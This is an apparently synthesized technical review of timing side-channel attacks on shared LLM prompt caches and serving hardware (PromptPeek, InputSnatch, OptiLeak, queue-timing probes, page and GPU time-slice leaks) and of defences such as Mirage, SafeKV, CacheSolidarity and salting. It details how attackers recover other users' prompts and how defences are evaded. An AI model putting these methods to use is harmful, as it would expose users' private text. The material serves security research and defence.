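The table gives the range of success rates across the three models at the largest budget.

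| Defence | Early Bird | InputSnatch | OptiLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2–92.4% | 0.0–59.4% | 67.6–81.8% |
| Separate caches | 0.5–1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cache salting | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SafeKV | 0.5–2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mirage | 0.0–0.2% | 0.0–0.4% | 0.0% |

All four defences stop nearly every attack, and the differences between them are too small to rank them. A rate of 0.5% is impossible with 500 samples, so the researchers probably tested the other defences on fewer prompts, perhaps 200, in which case 0.5% is a single success.

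Mirage appears to leave a tiny leak of the combined name and condition, although Yan and Zhang describe recovery of the pair as strictly at chance. In their results, InputSnatch recovered the pair for two of 500 prompts (0.4%) on each of the two larger models. Random choice from 250,000 pairs would almost never succeed twice in 500 attempts.

### What ordinary users pay

On public text, which Mirage does not monitor, the median time to first token rose from 54.4 to 55.2 milliseconds. Isolation raised it by 44 to 46% on the 14-billion-parameter model, because the engine had to recompute prompt openings that customers could otherwise have shared.

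That increase of roughly 45% comes from a server that handled one request at a time. Yan and Zhang also tested the Llama model with up to 16 requests at once and 64 customers sharing one sensitive opening. The cost of isolation then depended on the load:

| Requests per second | No defence | Separate caches | SafeKV | Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86 ms | 88 ms | 88 ms | 91 ms |
| 16 | 542 ms | 1,858 ms | 1,777 ms | 611 ms |

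At the lower load, isolation added almost no delay and Mirage was slightly slower. Near the server's capacity, the repeated work created long queues, and isolation more than tripled the delay. A provider could therefore gain a lot from Mirage under heavy load, but would gain little with capacity to spare.

Users who work with sensitive text may notice the delays. On the Llama model, a first request under a sensitive opening took 150 milliseconds, the same as without a defence, and a request during an attack took 418 milliseconds. Yan and Zhang say the falling score spares genuine users, but under their formula it does so only for repeated requests. If a doctor asks one question about a patient's record and a different one ten minutes later, the score has by then fallen from 1 to 0.05. The new question adds 1, and the total of 1.05 triggers the delay. The published tests of ordinary use measure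 only the first request.

This gets worse if all users share one score. In a stress test of a shared score, Mirage delayed 93% of legitimate requests, typically from 25 to 87 milliseconds. Giving each user a separate score removed the delays, but this was tested only in a simulation. Separate scores also give an attacker one undelayed guess for every additional account, and Yan and Zhang report no test against an attacker with many authenticated accounts.

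### An attacker who knows the defence

Yan and Zhang also tested attackers who know how Mirage works. One measures each candidate 20 times and trains a classifier to separate delayed hits from misses. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the classifier ranks a random hit above a random miss. Guessing scores 0.5. The attacker scored 0.96 without a defence and 0.53 against Mirage.

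Another attacker examines the whole answer, including the gaps between tokens. Without a defence, those gaps alone gave an AUC of 0.90 on the Llama model, so hiding only the time to first token would leave a strong signal. Mirage reduced that AUC to 0.53, but on the DeepSeek model it reduced the AUC for the gaps only from 0.81 to 0.63.

Yan and Zhang's main estimate of the remaining leak is more favourable than that last result. They convert the AUC of 0.53 into a gap of 2 × 0.53 − 1 = 0.06, which they treat as at most 0.06 bits per test, or about 17 tests per bit. The same calculation for 0.63 gives 0.26 bits per test, or about four tests per bit. Neither conversion is exact, because the formula is meant for balanced accuracy, not AUC. They also replace any AUC below 0.5 with its mirror image above 0.5, so chance alone can produce a score slightly above 0.5. Still, the evidence of protection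 is weakest for the largest model they tested.

An attacker could wait for the score to fall before each new guess. In an idealised version of this attack, Yan and Zhang assumed that the score returned to zero before every guess, that the victim's text stayed in the cache throughout and that the attacker's own guesses did not disturb it. The correct candidate ranked first 76.5% of the time, compared with about 0.5% by chance. In a more realistic test with eight candidates, the attacker was right 12.0% of the time, no better than chance.

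They argue that a busy server would discard the victim's text long before the attack could finish. But how long text stays cached depends on the provider. Sun and Xiao found advertised retention times of up to 24 hours, and Wang and colleagues point out that providers increasingly move cached text to cheaper memory to keep it longer.

### Other engines, busier servers and the choice of attacks

SGLang matched cached text one token at a time in Yan and Zhang's tests, which helps an attacker. vLLM matches 16-token blocks, so an attacker gets no signal until an entire block is right. Wang and colleagues suggest that OptiLeak would extend to vLLM because vLLM matches single tokens, but vLLM's documentation contradicts that premise. A known template can fill most of a block and leave less to guess, which may be why InputSnatch depends on one. The order signal also disappears if an engine serves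 requests in order of arrival.

All the undefended success rates come from a server that handled one request at a time. Yan and Zhang repeated some tests against Mirage with up to 16 requests at once, and the order attack failed on all 120 targets. They give no undefended results for the same load, so it isn't clear how much of that failure was due to Mirage. Abu Bakar's experiments on vLLM suggest the load itself could matter, since background requests sharply reduced the gap between hits and misses.

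The tests were also limited to models of up to 14 billion parameters, each running on a single A40. Larger models should produce larger timing differences, but providers often spread them over several processors, which could change the timings in other ways.

Yan and Zhang chose the attacks, adapted them and wrote the test prompts, and these choices may have favoured their own defence, Mirage. The tested version of Mirage identifies sensitive text partly from lists of medical conditions and census names, and the test prompts contain similar names and conditions. Yan and Zhang acknowledge the risk of fitting the detector to the benchmark, and suggest that providers treat a whole service as sensitive by default. They did not run PromptPeek, although OptiLeak covers the same signal.

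The version of Early Bird they tested also seems to guess in almost random order, which matters because Mirage allows one undelayed guess. That allowance is nearly harmless if the first guess is right 0.2% of the time, but a well-trained attacker may often guess the next word of an ordinary sentence on the first try. Song and colleagues have published their code, so another group could test Mirage against the original attack and its trained guesser.

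## Testing defences for shared prompt caches

Mirage is one of several designs that keep a shared cache but try to hide what is in it. The papers introducing these designs used different attackers, leakage measures and workloads in their tests. Sun and Xiao then evaluated several of the designs under a stricter definition of leakage and found that some left a cached text almost as easy to detect as before.

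A provider can limit which text customers share, change when they receive their answers, or react to suspicious requests. Most published defences combine these approaches.

### Salting and the cost of isolation

Cache salting limits sharing to a single account. vLLM computes the key of each block from its tokens and the key of the block before it, so a salt added to the first key changes all the later ones. According to *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026), vLLM introduced salting after a public security advisory about timing leaks.

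*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) presents KVGov, a defence based on salting that derives each account's salt from the account's identifier and a secret known only to the provider. The assumed attacker is an ordinary customer who can time their own requests to the millisecond. In simulation, the PromptPeek, Early Bird and InputSnatch attacks succeeded 100% of the time without a defence and 0% with KVGov. Addagada notes that both figures follow from the simulation's design, because an attacker with a different salt can never match the victim's blocks. The results confirm that the scoring works, but the security claim depends on the cryptography.

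Computing the salt adds 1.3 microseconds per request. Losing the sharing adds a larger delay, which Addagada didn't measure. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that separate caches raised time to first token by 2.3 to 8.9% for a Llama model with 13 billion parameters and by 8.3 to 38.9% for one with 70 billion. In long conversations with DeepSeek-R1, the increase was 118%. The delay depends on how much customers' prompts overlap. Reuse between users was 9% in one chat dataset that Chu and colleagues examined, 25% in another and 63% in a collection of task prompts.

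Addagada suggests a faster version that adds the salt only where the private part of a prompt begins. For a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, this would keep an estimated 93% of the time saved by full sharing. The estimate is an extrapolation from other measurements, and vLLM's salting option doesn't support the method. Other customers could still detect that someone had used the shared part.

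Salting separates accounts, but one account may include people who need protection from each other. A reseller may serve thousands of users through one account, and they would all share a cache. Sun and Xiao recommend that whoever knows which users to separate, such as the reseller, pass the engine a different key for each group.

### Sharing only text judged safe

SafeKV, a defence proposed by Chu and colleagues, keeps every new cache block private until a background check clears it for sharing between customers. The check uses simple rules to detect patterns such as phone numbers, and a small language model to examine what the rules miss. If the small model's result is uncertain, the model that serves customers classifies the block.

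The assumed attacker can open many accounts, coordinate them and time every token. Chu and colleagues report an average defence success rate of more than 94%. This rate is the share of probing periods in which the attacker could not reliably tell a hit from a miss on sensitive text. It depends on what counts as reliable, and it doesn't measure how strong the signal was in the remaining periods.

SafeKV's protection depends on the accuracy of its classifier. The small model was about 97% accurate on ordinary test prompts, but only about 50% accurate on longer ones whose sensitivity depended on context. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded 90% on those longer prompts, but SafeKV uses a larger model only when the small one is unsure, so the small model's confident mistakes go uncorrected.

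As a fallback, SafeKV monitors how customers reuse each shared block through the ratio

$$\text{reuse diversity} = \frac{\text{number of different users}}{\text{number of hits}},$$

and makes a block private again if the pattern looks suspicious. The paper is inconsistent about which pattern that is. One passage treats an unusually high ratio as suspicious and another a persistently low one. The difference matters because an attacker who spreads requests over many accounts raises the ratio, while one who repeats them from a single account lowers it. In the test, the attacker's ability to separate hits from misses fell to chance once the safeguard acted, but it was high until then. An attacker who needs only one answer could already have it.

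SafeKV avoided much of the slowdown caused by isolating customers' caches. In long conversations, it raised time to first token by 11.7% on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and by 34.3% on DeepSeek-R1, compared with 50.4% and 118% for separate caches. These gains depend on having spare hardware for the classifier. SafeKV's code isn't public, so Pennas and colleagues wrote their own version and ran the classifier on the same GPU as the model serving customers. Its checks took 2.6 seconds on average, compared with about 0.12 seconds in the original tests, and customers could not share cached text until the checks finished.

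CachePrune, a 2026 design by a team that includes several of the PromptPeek researchers, also shares only text that it classifies as non-sensitive. According to Sun and Xiao, at its strictest it shares only fixed system prompts and retrieved documents. Its attacker model treats timing as a yes-or-no signal of whether a request reused cached text.

Sharing retrieved documents is risky even if the documents are public, because the choice of document depends on the user's private question. Sun and Xiao tested this with a question-answering system that looks up passages from Wikipedia. An attacker who knew when the victim asked a question picked the right passage out of four 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% of the time at half capacity, compared with 25% for guessing. They used an ordinary shared cache and did not run CachePrune.

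### Flagging text that a second customer uses

CacheSolidarity, by Pennas and colleagues, records which customer created each block and ignores the content of prompts. When a second customer reuses a block, CacheSolidarity allows the cache hit but flags the block. From then on, other customers can't reuse the owner's text beyond that block.

Pennas and colleagues assume a strong attacker who sees exactly which blocks of their own request were cache hits. They prove that, under CacheSolidarity, this attacker can't distinguish two caches that differ only in the text of other customers' blocks, with two exceptions. The defence doesn't protect the first block of a prompt, and it doesn't stop an attacker whose first guess at an unflagged block is correct.

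To estimate how often these exceptions matter, the researchers took four public collections of prompts, masked the personal details and had a language model guess them. On average, 0.64% of prompts had a secret in the first block, and the model guessed the secret on the first try in 3.24%. Subtracting both from 100% gives the study's main security result, that CacheSolidarity protects 96.12% of prompts. The figure depends on the model used for guessing, which was a version of BERT, a small language model from 2018. A stronger model would probably guess more secrets on the first try. The researchers' version of SafeKV protected 96.95% of the same prompts.

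CacheSolidarity kept time to first token within 6% of an unprotected shared cache across the tested models, and its latency was up to 30% lower than with separate caches. It can switch off its protection when the server is so busy that hits and misses take about the same time. This saves work but assumes that an attacker can learn only from the response to its own guess.

### Noise and audits

Addagada also tested other defences separately from salting, including one that adds random noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds to response times. In the simulation, a cache hit takes 5 milliseconds and a miss takes 50. The noise cut PromptPeek's success rate from 100% to either 0.3% or 0.5%, as different parts of the paper give different figures.

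The simulated attacker's scoring rule explains most of this result. An attack counts as a success only if the attacker's timings have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the victim's pattern of hits and misses. Noise of this size lowers the expected correlation to at most about 0.75, whatever the share of hits. An attacker who judged only whether a single response was closer to 5 or 50 milliseconds would still have an advantage of about 0.74. The same noise left InputSnatch at 100%, but only because the simulation let that attacker check the cache directly instead of timing responses.

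KVGov's audits are a separate precaution. The provider can inspect only some customers, and it chooses customer i with probability

$$p_i = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\lambda}{v_i}\right),$$

where v<sub>i</sub> is the value of that customer's data and λ is set so that the probabilities use up the audit budget. An attacker's expected gain is then the same for every customer who may be audited. In a calculation with ten customers of unequal value, this rule reduced the attacker's expected gain by 12.6% compared with random audits. The figure describes the incentives of an attacker, not how much the cache leaks.

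| Defence | What the assumed attacker observes | Leakage measure and result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KVGov (salting) | Time to first token of its own requests | Simulated attack success: 0%, by design | 1.3 microseconds per request; lost sharing not measured |
| SafeKV | Timing of its own requests from many accounts | Periods in which hits and misses look alike: over 94% | 11.7% and 34.3% longer time to first token on two models |
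| CacheSolidarity | Exact hits and misses of its own requests | Prompts protected: 96.12% | Time to first token within 6% of a shared cache |

A reader can't rank these results. SafeKV's rate counts periods of probing, CacheSolidarity's counts prompts, and KVGov's counts simulated recoveries.

### One workload in two versions

Sun and Xiao test every defence the same way, by comparing two versions of the same workload, which they call worlds. In the hit world, the victim sends the secret text. In the miss world, the victim sends an equally long text that nobody else uses, and everything else stays the same. In both worlds, the attacker then sends a probe, which is a request containing the secret text, and tries to tell from its own observations which world it is in. The score is the advantage, where a "cached" answer counts as a true positive in the hit world and a false positive in the miss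 world.

The attacker gets one probe per secret. It has a few ordinary accounts, stays within their rate limits and neither sees nor controls other customers' traffic. It may use everything the service sends to those accounts, including error messages, bills and the timing of all later requests. A defence is perfect only if all of these observations are equally likely in both worlds.

The definition excludes leaks through the victim's own behaviour. For example, the length of the victim's answers must be fixed, because if a secret made them longer, an attacker could learn about it even without a shared cache. Under these conditions, salting per account leaks nothing between accounts.

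A low advantage also limits attacks that choose from a list of candidates. If the candidates have equal length and differ only in one section that lines up with the cache's blocks, and the advantage is at most ε, the attacker's chance of naming the right one is at most

$$\mu + (1 - \mu) \times 2\varepsilon,$$

where μ is the chance of guessing correctly without any observation. With μ = 1% and ε = 0.01, the attacker can't exceed about 3%. This holds for services that use the content of prompts only to look up the cache. A high advantage, by contrast, doesn't mean that an attacker can recover an unknown text.

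### Why the saving reaches other requests

The defences described so far, and most earlier attacks, focus on the response to the probe itself. Sun and Xiao study the effect of the computing time that a cache hit saves. Serving engines don't pause while requests are waiting, so a hit that removes work from the queue lets the requests behind it run sooner.

Suppose each engine step has room for 2,048 tokens. A request with 3,000 tokens of work ahead of it starts in the second step. If a cache hit removes 1,024 of those tokens, 1,976 remain, and the request starts in the first step. Every other request in the queue also moves forward by 1,024 tokens. The engine doesn't divide the saving among them, so each one carries the full signal.

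Rounding to whole steps can make the timing signal much larger than the time a cache hit saves. On an idle engine, a hit of only 16 tokens made some queued requests finish a full step (about 156 milliseconds) earlier. The probe's own response time hardly changed and gave the attacker an advantage of 0.07, compared with 0.987 from the timing of the queued requests.

An attacker can detect a cache hit from its own unrelated requests. Delaying the response to the probe doesn't prevent this, because the engine has already started its next task.

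The difference persists on a busy server. Sun and Xiao replayed a public record of requests to Microsoft's Azure service as background traffic. With the server at up to half of its capacity, queued requests revealed texts of 256 tokens or more with an advantage of at least 0.98. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the response time of the probe itself gave an advantage of only −0.03 to 0.19 at a quarter and half of capacity. After weaker results in a first run, they changed the method for a second run, then repeated the second run with every setting unchanged and new random data.

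The false-alarm rate was low enough for some practical use. In an analysis done after the runs, the attacker reported an uncached text as cached once in 782 trials, which puts the true rate below 0.61% with 95% confidence. At that bound, if one candidate in 100 were really cached, at least 62% of alarms would be correct. If one in 1,000 were cached, that minimum would fall to 14%.

This result also raises a doubt about CacheSolidarity's off switch, which disables protection when the attacker's own hits and misses take about the same time. Queued requests can still give the attacker information under those conditions. The switch is missing from the public code, so Sun and Xiao tested CacheSolidarity with protection always on.

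### Results by class of defence

Several defences exist only as suggestions in papers about attacks. Sun and Xiao tested an ideal version of each, at least as good as anything a provider could build.

| Defence | What Sun and Xiao tested | Advantage left |
|---|---|---|
| Make only the hit request look like a miss | Ideal version on vLLM and SGLang | 0.96–0.99 |
| Add 20 ms noise to every response | Noise added to recorded timings | Above 0.98 for texts of 1,024 tokens or more |
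| Add larger random delays | Delays added to recorded timings | 0.1 when the mean delay is 9–16 times the time saved |
| CacheSolidarity, first hit by another customer | Original code with a small repair | 0.98 |
| CacheSolidarity, through its flags | Original code with a small repair | 0.97–0.98 |
| Share only text judged safe (SafeKV, CachePrune) | Analysis, without running the systems | Shared text stays detectable |

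The row on noise shows that noise of the size Addagada simulated would not protect a shared cache. It doesn't test KVGov as a whole, because KVGov's main protection is salting. The one exception on an idle engine was a hit of 256 tokens that moved later requests by only 10 milliseconds, which gave an advantage of 0.67. Under load, the noise at first lowered the advantage to between 0.41 and 0.95, but a better analysis of the same recordings restored it to at least 0.987.

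Noise fails because an attacker can average it out over several responses. Suppose the attacker compares the average timing of two groups of k responses, and a hit changes the difference between them by s. If the engine's own variation is negligible, independent Gaussian delays with standard deviation σ leave an advantage of at least

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{k}{8}}\right) - 1,$$

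where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With eight responses in each group, a saving of 69 milliseconds and noise of 20, the result is above 0.99. Lowering it to 0.1 would take noise of about 550 milliseconds.

In the measurements with exponential delays, the provider had to delay every response by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to reduce the attacker's advantage to 0.1. Most delays in that range would be several times longer than the time caching saves. These results apply under the assumption that each response is delayed independently. Averaging would help the attacker less if the provider shifted all responses together, and Sun and Xiao leave some forms of that defence as open questions.

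The CacheSolidarity results are consistent with the proof by Pennas and colleagues. Their theorem excludes an attacker's first hit on an unflagged block, which the first CacheSolidarity row in the table measures. The theorem also doesn't cover the leak through flags, because it compares caches with identical flags. In Sun and Xiao's two worlds, the victim's request leaves different flags, which change how much of the attacker's later request is a hit. The 96.12% of protected prompts and the advantage of 0.98 can both be right, because the first depends on how hard a secret is to guess and the second is for an attacker who is assumed to have the right candidate already.

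Older defences from other fields withhold the time saved by a cache hit from customers, for example by releasing results on a fixed schedule. A fixed schedule still leaked information in a small experiment that ran only a model's matrix multiplications. After a hit the GPU was briefly idle, which made its next steps faster, so fewer results missed their deadlines. The attacker's advantage was 0.98 with no safety margin in the schedule and 0.55 with a margin of 2%. A margin of 5% hid the signal in one run but not in a repetition with a different calibration.

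### Why a visible benefit is a signal

The measurements cover particular defences, but Sun and Xiao also prove a limit for any defence. Suppose k other accounts have written a text x, and no permitted attacker can detect a shared text with an advantage above ε. Then the average benefit that a customer gets from x is at most

$$R \times k \times \varepsilon,$$

where R is the range of possible values. If waiting times are between 0 and 1,000 milliseconds, five other accounts have written the text and ε is 0.01, caching can shorten the customer's average wait by at most 50 milliseconds. If ε is 0, the customer gains nothing.

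For this argument, the customer is a possible attacker. If the text in one of the other accounts in the real workload is replaced with something unique, the customer's view can change by at most ε, because a larger change would let the customer detect the shared text with an advantage above ε. Replacing the text in all k accounts, one at a time, changes the view by at most kε. No other account then has the text, so the customer can't benefit from sharing it. Any benefit in the real workload therefore can't exceed that total change.

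The proof assumes that the customer stays within the rate limits and that the other accounts meet the conditions on victims, such as fixed answer lengths. It holds regardless of how the provider uses customers' identities. It is an open question whether a provider could give the benefit only to very large customers who exceed the rate limits and hide it from everyone else.

The limit loosens as more accounts share a text. With 1,000 other accounts and ε = 0.001, it allows the full range R, so the theorem doesn't rule out useful sharing of a very common system prompt with low leakage per text. Identifying common text safely is difficult, though. One proposal is to share a text only after a secret, random number of accounts have used it, but an attacker with enough accounts can make any text reach the threshold.

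A provider can in principle eliminate leakage by keeping the whole saving from the shared cache. The engine skips the cached work but releases every answer when it would have been ready without sharing between accounts. Sun and Xiao prove that this works on one server with exact timers and computations whose results don't depend on the other requests in the batch, which the tested version of vLLM lacks. The provider would also have to add a little time to many steps, because it knows only roughly how long the skipped work would have taken. In one illustration with a fully loaded server, this extra time used up the saving from a 1,024-token cache hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds.

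### Text length, load and routing

Sun and Xiao's method is weaker on shorter texts. Under their theorem, it couldn't work below about 34 tokens on a busy engine with the GPU they used most, and the shortest texts they tested under load had 256 tokens. A larger step budget weakens the method further on short texts. On a GPU with a default budget of 8,192 tokens, its advantage for a 1,024-token text was at most 0.45.

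Load, the number of servers and the routing of requests also affect the results. The table gives the advantage at a quarter and at half of capacity. Most values are based on 30 to 80 trials in each world.

| Set-up | Text length in tokens | A quarter of capacity | Half of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers, requests go to matching cached text | 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Four servers, requests go to matching cached text | 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
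| Four servers, requests go to matching cached text | 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Two servers, requests take turns | 1,024 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Four servers, requests take turns | 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| One server with a 70-billion-parameter model | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| One server with an H100 GPU | 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

When a service sends requests to its servers in turn, a single probe often reaches a server that doesn't hold the victim's text. This protects the victim only by making the cache less useful, since an honest user's request misses the text just as often. An attacker who probed every server recovered an advantage of 0.34 to 0.84.

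On one server, the advantage varied between 0.66 and 0.98 at three-quarters of capacity, mainly because the engine had discarded the victim's text to make room. The same happened with the 70-billion-parameter model at half of capacity, partly because the attacker's requests filled the memory. A provider that guaranteed to keep cached text for a certain time would remove this accidental protection.

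The proofs exclude mixture-of-experts models, which use different parts of the network for different text, so how long a step takes can depend on the text. The attack still worked on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the only such model in the study, with an advantage of 0.948 to 1.000 at up to half of capacity.

When Sun and Xiao placed a standard encrypted gateway in front of their server, the advantage fell to between 0.882 and 0.975 and the false-alarm rate rose to 2.5–2.9%. At those rates, fewer than three alarms in ten would be correct if one candidate in 100 were cached. They did not test any commercial service, long internet routes that might reorder requests, or several servers that share one pool of cached text.

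### How the results bear on Mirage

Yan and Zhang claim that Mirage reduces attacks almost to guessing, but neither their results nor Sun and Xiao's show whether the queue would reveal a hit under Mirage. Sun and Xiao did not test Mirage or include it in their list of defences. Yan and Zhang ran three published attacks, but not Sun and Xiao's. In Yan and Zhang's tests, attackers who know about the defence measure response times for their own guesses, not for unrelated requests queued behind them.

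Both studies assume the attacker is an ordinary customer with several accounts who can time all their own requests, although Yan and Zhang's tests involve many guesses and Sun and Xiao's only one. Their metrics differ more. Yan and Zhang count how often an attacker finds a secret among many candidates, while Sun and Xiao measure how well an attacker can confirm one known candidate. An attacker with 467 equally likely candidates and one undelayed answer would confirm the secret only once in 467 attempts, or 0.2% of the time, even if that answer were perfectly informative and the advantage for the tested candidate were therefore 1.

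Mirage's undelayed first guess gives the attacker such an answer, and Yan and Zhang don't claim to hide everything it reveals. Mirage also keeps a visible benefit for public text, and they accept that others can detect that text. This is consistent with Sun and Xiao's theorem.

The answers that Mirage does delay may still leak through the queue, which is a more serious open question. When a hit saves GPU time, that time goes to other waiting requests. Yan and Zhang present this as a strength, but it is the same saving that Sun and Xiao measure. Mirage shuffles simultaneous answers only within a group that shares a sensitive opening, so unrelated requests behind a hit could still finish earlier. Sun and Xiao's ideal disguise hid the probe completely and still left the attacker an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99, which is a good reason to expect a leak. But that disguise had none of Mirage's other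 mechanisms, such as its score for repeated guesses, so the result doesn't replace a test of Mirage itself.

Such a test would need no new attack and little new hardware. Mirage does not change the engine's work, so researchers could apply its delays to recordings of both worlds from an unmodified engine, as Sun and Xiao did with random delays.

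## Measurements at the level of processors and GPUs

A customer with ordinary API access has to time the service remotely, and gets one delay per request or token that combines computation, queueing and network travel. A program running on the same machine as the model can measure much smaller events, such as a single memory lookup, and the machine's operator can observe even more.

### What the hardware exposes

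A processor keeps recently used data in small, fast caches. When two programs share a cache, one program's data can push out the other's, which then takes slightly longer to read back. A program that times its own reads can therefore infer which part of the cache the other program used, without reading that program's data.

GPUs leak information through scheduling. By default, an Nvidia GPU switches between programs, giving each one sole use of the hardware for a short period called a time slice. If another program gets a time slice before a task finishes, the task takes longer, and the delay shows how long the other program ran. Execution time can also depend on the data, because some chips multiply faster when many of the numbers are zero.

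A hostile host is a cloud operator, or an intruder with the operator's powers, who spies on customers. Confidential virtual machines are meant to prevent this by encrypting the customer's memory. The host still manages that memory, so it can find out which 4-kilobyte pages the virtual machine uses and when. Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025) note in *SNPeek* that Intel, AMD and Arm all exclude leakage through memory pages and caches from the protection they promise, which leaves software developers to deal with it.

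Four recent studies measure these kinds of leakage. In *Detokenization Leaks*, the attacker uses the processor's cache to recover a local model's answers. In *SparSEEty*, a hostile host uses memory pages to recover prompts and answers. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (USENIX Security 2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues use GPU time slices to identify a model while another program trains it. In *THOR* (2025), Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues use execution time on an Intel processor to find which of a model's weights are zero.

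| | *Detokenization Leaks* | *SparSEEty* | Kim and colleagues | Dizani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Answer | Prompt and answer | Which of 20 image models is in training | Which of 64 weights are zero |
| Hardware | Intel Core i7-8650U and i7-11700K | Intel Xeon Gold 6548Y+ with TDX, Intel's confidential virtual machines | Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, 3080 and 4090 | Intel Xeon Gold 5420+ with AMX |
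| Attacker's access | Ordinary program on the same processor core; can query the model | Control of the host; copy of the model's weights | Ordinary program on the same GPU | Ordinary program on the same server; can query the model |
| Samples | 50 traces per token | 100 prompts from each of five collections | 1,000 test traces per GPU and condition | 50 minutes of timing; number not stated |
| Metric | Share of answers that a language model judges equivalent | BLEU, the overlap of short word sequences, from 0 to 1 | F1 score | Share of weights classified correctly |
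| Result | 56–87% for general chat, 78–93% for medical advice | Above 0.95 | 94.4% on average | 100% |

The results are on four different scales, so they can't rank the attacks.

### Recovering text from memory accesses

A language model produces each token as a number, and software looks up the matching text in a table. This lookup happens on the main processor even when the model runs on a GPU. Different tokens are stored in different places in the table, so looking them up affects different parts of the cache. *Detokenization Leaks* tested two widely used lookup libraries, from Llama.cpp and Hugging Face, and also attacked OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers.

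A single lookup reveals little about which token was processed. The attacker can distinguish 64 parts of the cache, while the two tested models have vocabularies of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, so an average of about 500 or 2,000 tokens share each part. If a lookup affected only one part, a perfect reading would give log<sub>2</sub>(64) = 6 bits, but identifying one of 32,000 equally likely tokens takes about 15 bits. Real traces are also noisy, and a classifier given one trace at a time identified the right token less than 1% of the time.

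To recover text, the researchers sorted the traces into 64 groups and trained a language model to turn a sequence of group labels into likely sentences. Weiss and colleagues had earlier used a similar method with token lengths. The order of the labels and the predictability of language make up for much of the information missing from each trace.

Whether medical or general conversations appear more exposed depends on the metric. The language model judge accepted more of the reconstructed medical answers than of the general ones, but a numerical measure of similarity in meaning scored medical answers lower (61 to 76%) than general chat (76 to 87%). The main tests seem to have assembled each answer from traces of separately repeated lookups, which may be cleaner than traces from a live conversation.

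*SparSEEty* recovers text more precisely but assumes a far more powerful attacker. PowerInfer, the engine it attacks, reads only the weights of neurons that a token activates. In the five tested models, one neuron's weights take up 6 or 8 kilobytes, which is more than a memory page, so a host that can tell which pages the engine reads can also tell which neurons are active. The attacker then runs a copy of the model, tries the most likely tokens at each position and keeps the first one that would activate the same neurons.

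Watching 100 neurons out of several hundred thousand was enough to raise BLEU above 0.95 for every model and collection. Each neuron gives a yes-or-no signal, and 15 ideal signals could distinguish 2<sup>15</sup> = 32,768 tokens, just more than the smallest vocabulary in the study. Real neurons are less informative. In the sparsest model, OPT-6.7b, the average neuron is active for about 1.5% of tokens, so it reveals at most

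$$-0.015\log_2(0.015) - 0.985\log_2(0.985) \approx 0.11 \text{ bits}.$$

BLEU depends heavily on the choice of neurons. The high scores came from neurons the researchers chose because together they distinguish tokens well. With 100 random neurons, BLEU for this model stayed below 0.1 on a collection of airline reviews.

This host disturbs the system it measures, unlike an observer who only listens to network traffic. Watching 15 to 100 neurons slowed the model by 3.7 to 7.2%, and watching every neuron in the first layer slowed it by 33 to 114%. Results at this level should therefore include the slowdown, which could alert the victim and may alter other timings.

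The attack's success also depends on how the engine divides work between the processor and the GPU. When the researchers assumed that the most active half of the neurons ran on a GPU, where the host couldn't observe them, BLEU for OPT-6.7b was only 0.03 even with 400 neurons. Three other models still reached a BLEU of 1 with 50 neurons. Two of the five models don't naturally leave many neurons inactive, so the researchers modified the engine to ignore the weaker half of the activations in each layer. Every virtual machine served a single user, whereas commercial services usually batch requests from many customers. The high scores therefore apply to a particular kind of private service rather than to confidential virtual machines in general.

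### Identifying models and finding zero weights

Kim and colleagues studied the training of image models, not the serving of language models. Training suits their method because it repeats the same work many times, which gives the attacker several chances to identify the model. Answering one prompt takes much less time, and they did not test whether an attacker could identify a model from time slices in that period.

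Each trace covers one round of training on 4,000 images. The classifier assigned each trace to one of 20 known models, so this is closed-world fingerprinting with a guessing baseline of 5%. Across the three GPUs, the F1 score averaged 94.8% when the victim trained on the same images as the attacker and 94.0% when the images were new. The pattern in a trace therefore depends mainly on the model. The paper gives 20,000 traces for the attacker's training set, but 100 rounds for each of 20 models would produce only 2,000, so the set's actual size is unclear.

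Other programs on the GPU reduced accuracy considerably. Kim and colleagues ran one, two or three background programs on an RTX 4090. The F1 score averaged 85.9% when the number of background programs was the same during training and attack, but 67.7% when it differed. The lowest score was 50.2%, for a classifier trained with one background program and tested with three. An attacker on a busy shared GPU would seldom know the exact mix of other programs in advance, though ordinary monitoring tools could give a rough idea.

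Nvidia acknowledged the findings but said that removing such leaks entirely would be difficult without a significant loss of performance. It recommended isolation features on recent server GPUs, such as dividing one GPU into physically separate instances. The three GPUs in the study are consumer cards, so the experiments don't test that protection.

Dizani and colleagues measured a different kind of timing leak in AMX, a matrix-multiplication unit in recent Intel server processors. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took an average of 54,005 clock cycles when the matrices contained no zeros, 45,953 when half the numbers were zero, and 38,747 (28% fewer than with no zeros) when all were zero. An attacker who controls a model's inputs can use this difference to find zero weights, because changing an input from zero to another number adds time only if the weight it is multiplied by is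 not zero.

After five minutes of timing, the attack had correctly classified 60% of the 64 weights as zero or nonzero, and after 50 minutes, all of them. The paper doesn't state how many weights were zero, so the early figure may be no better than guessing. Even complete success reveals only which weights are zero, not the values of the others.

The model had a single layer. At a rate of 64 weights in 50 minutes, finding the zeros in a model with 7 billion weights would take about 10,000 years, even if the signal stayed equally clear. The timing difference was significant only when AMX had not been used recently, so a server that constantly multiplies matrices would probably leak less. Dizani and colleagues suggest keeping AMX active as a defence, which increased power consumption by 2.6 to 12.3%.

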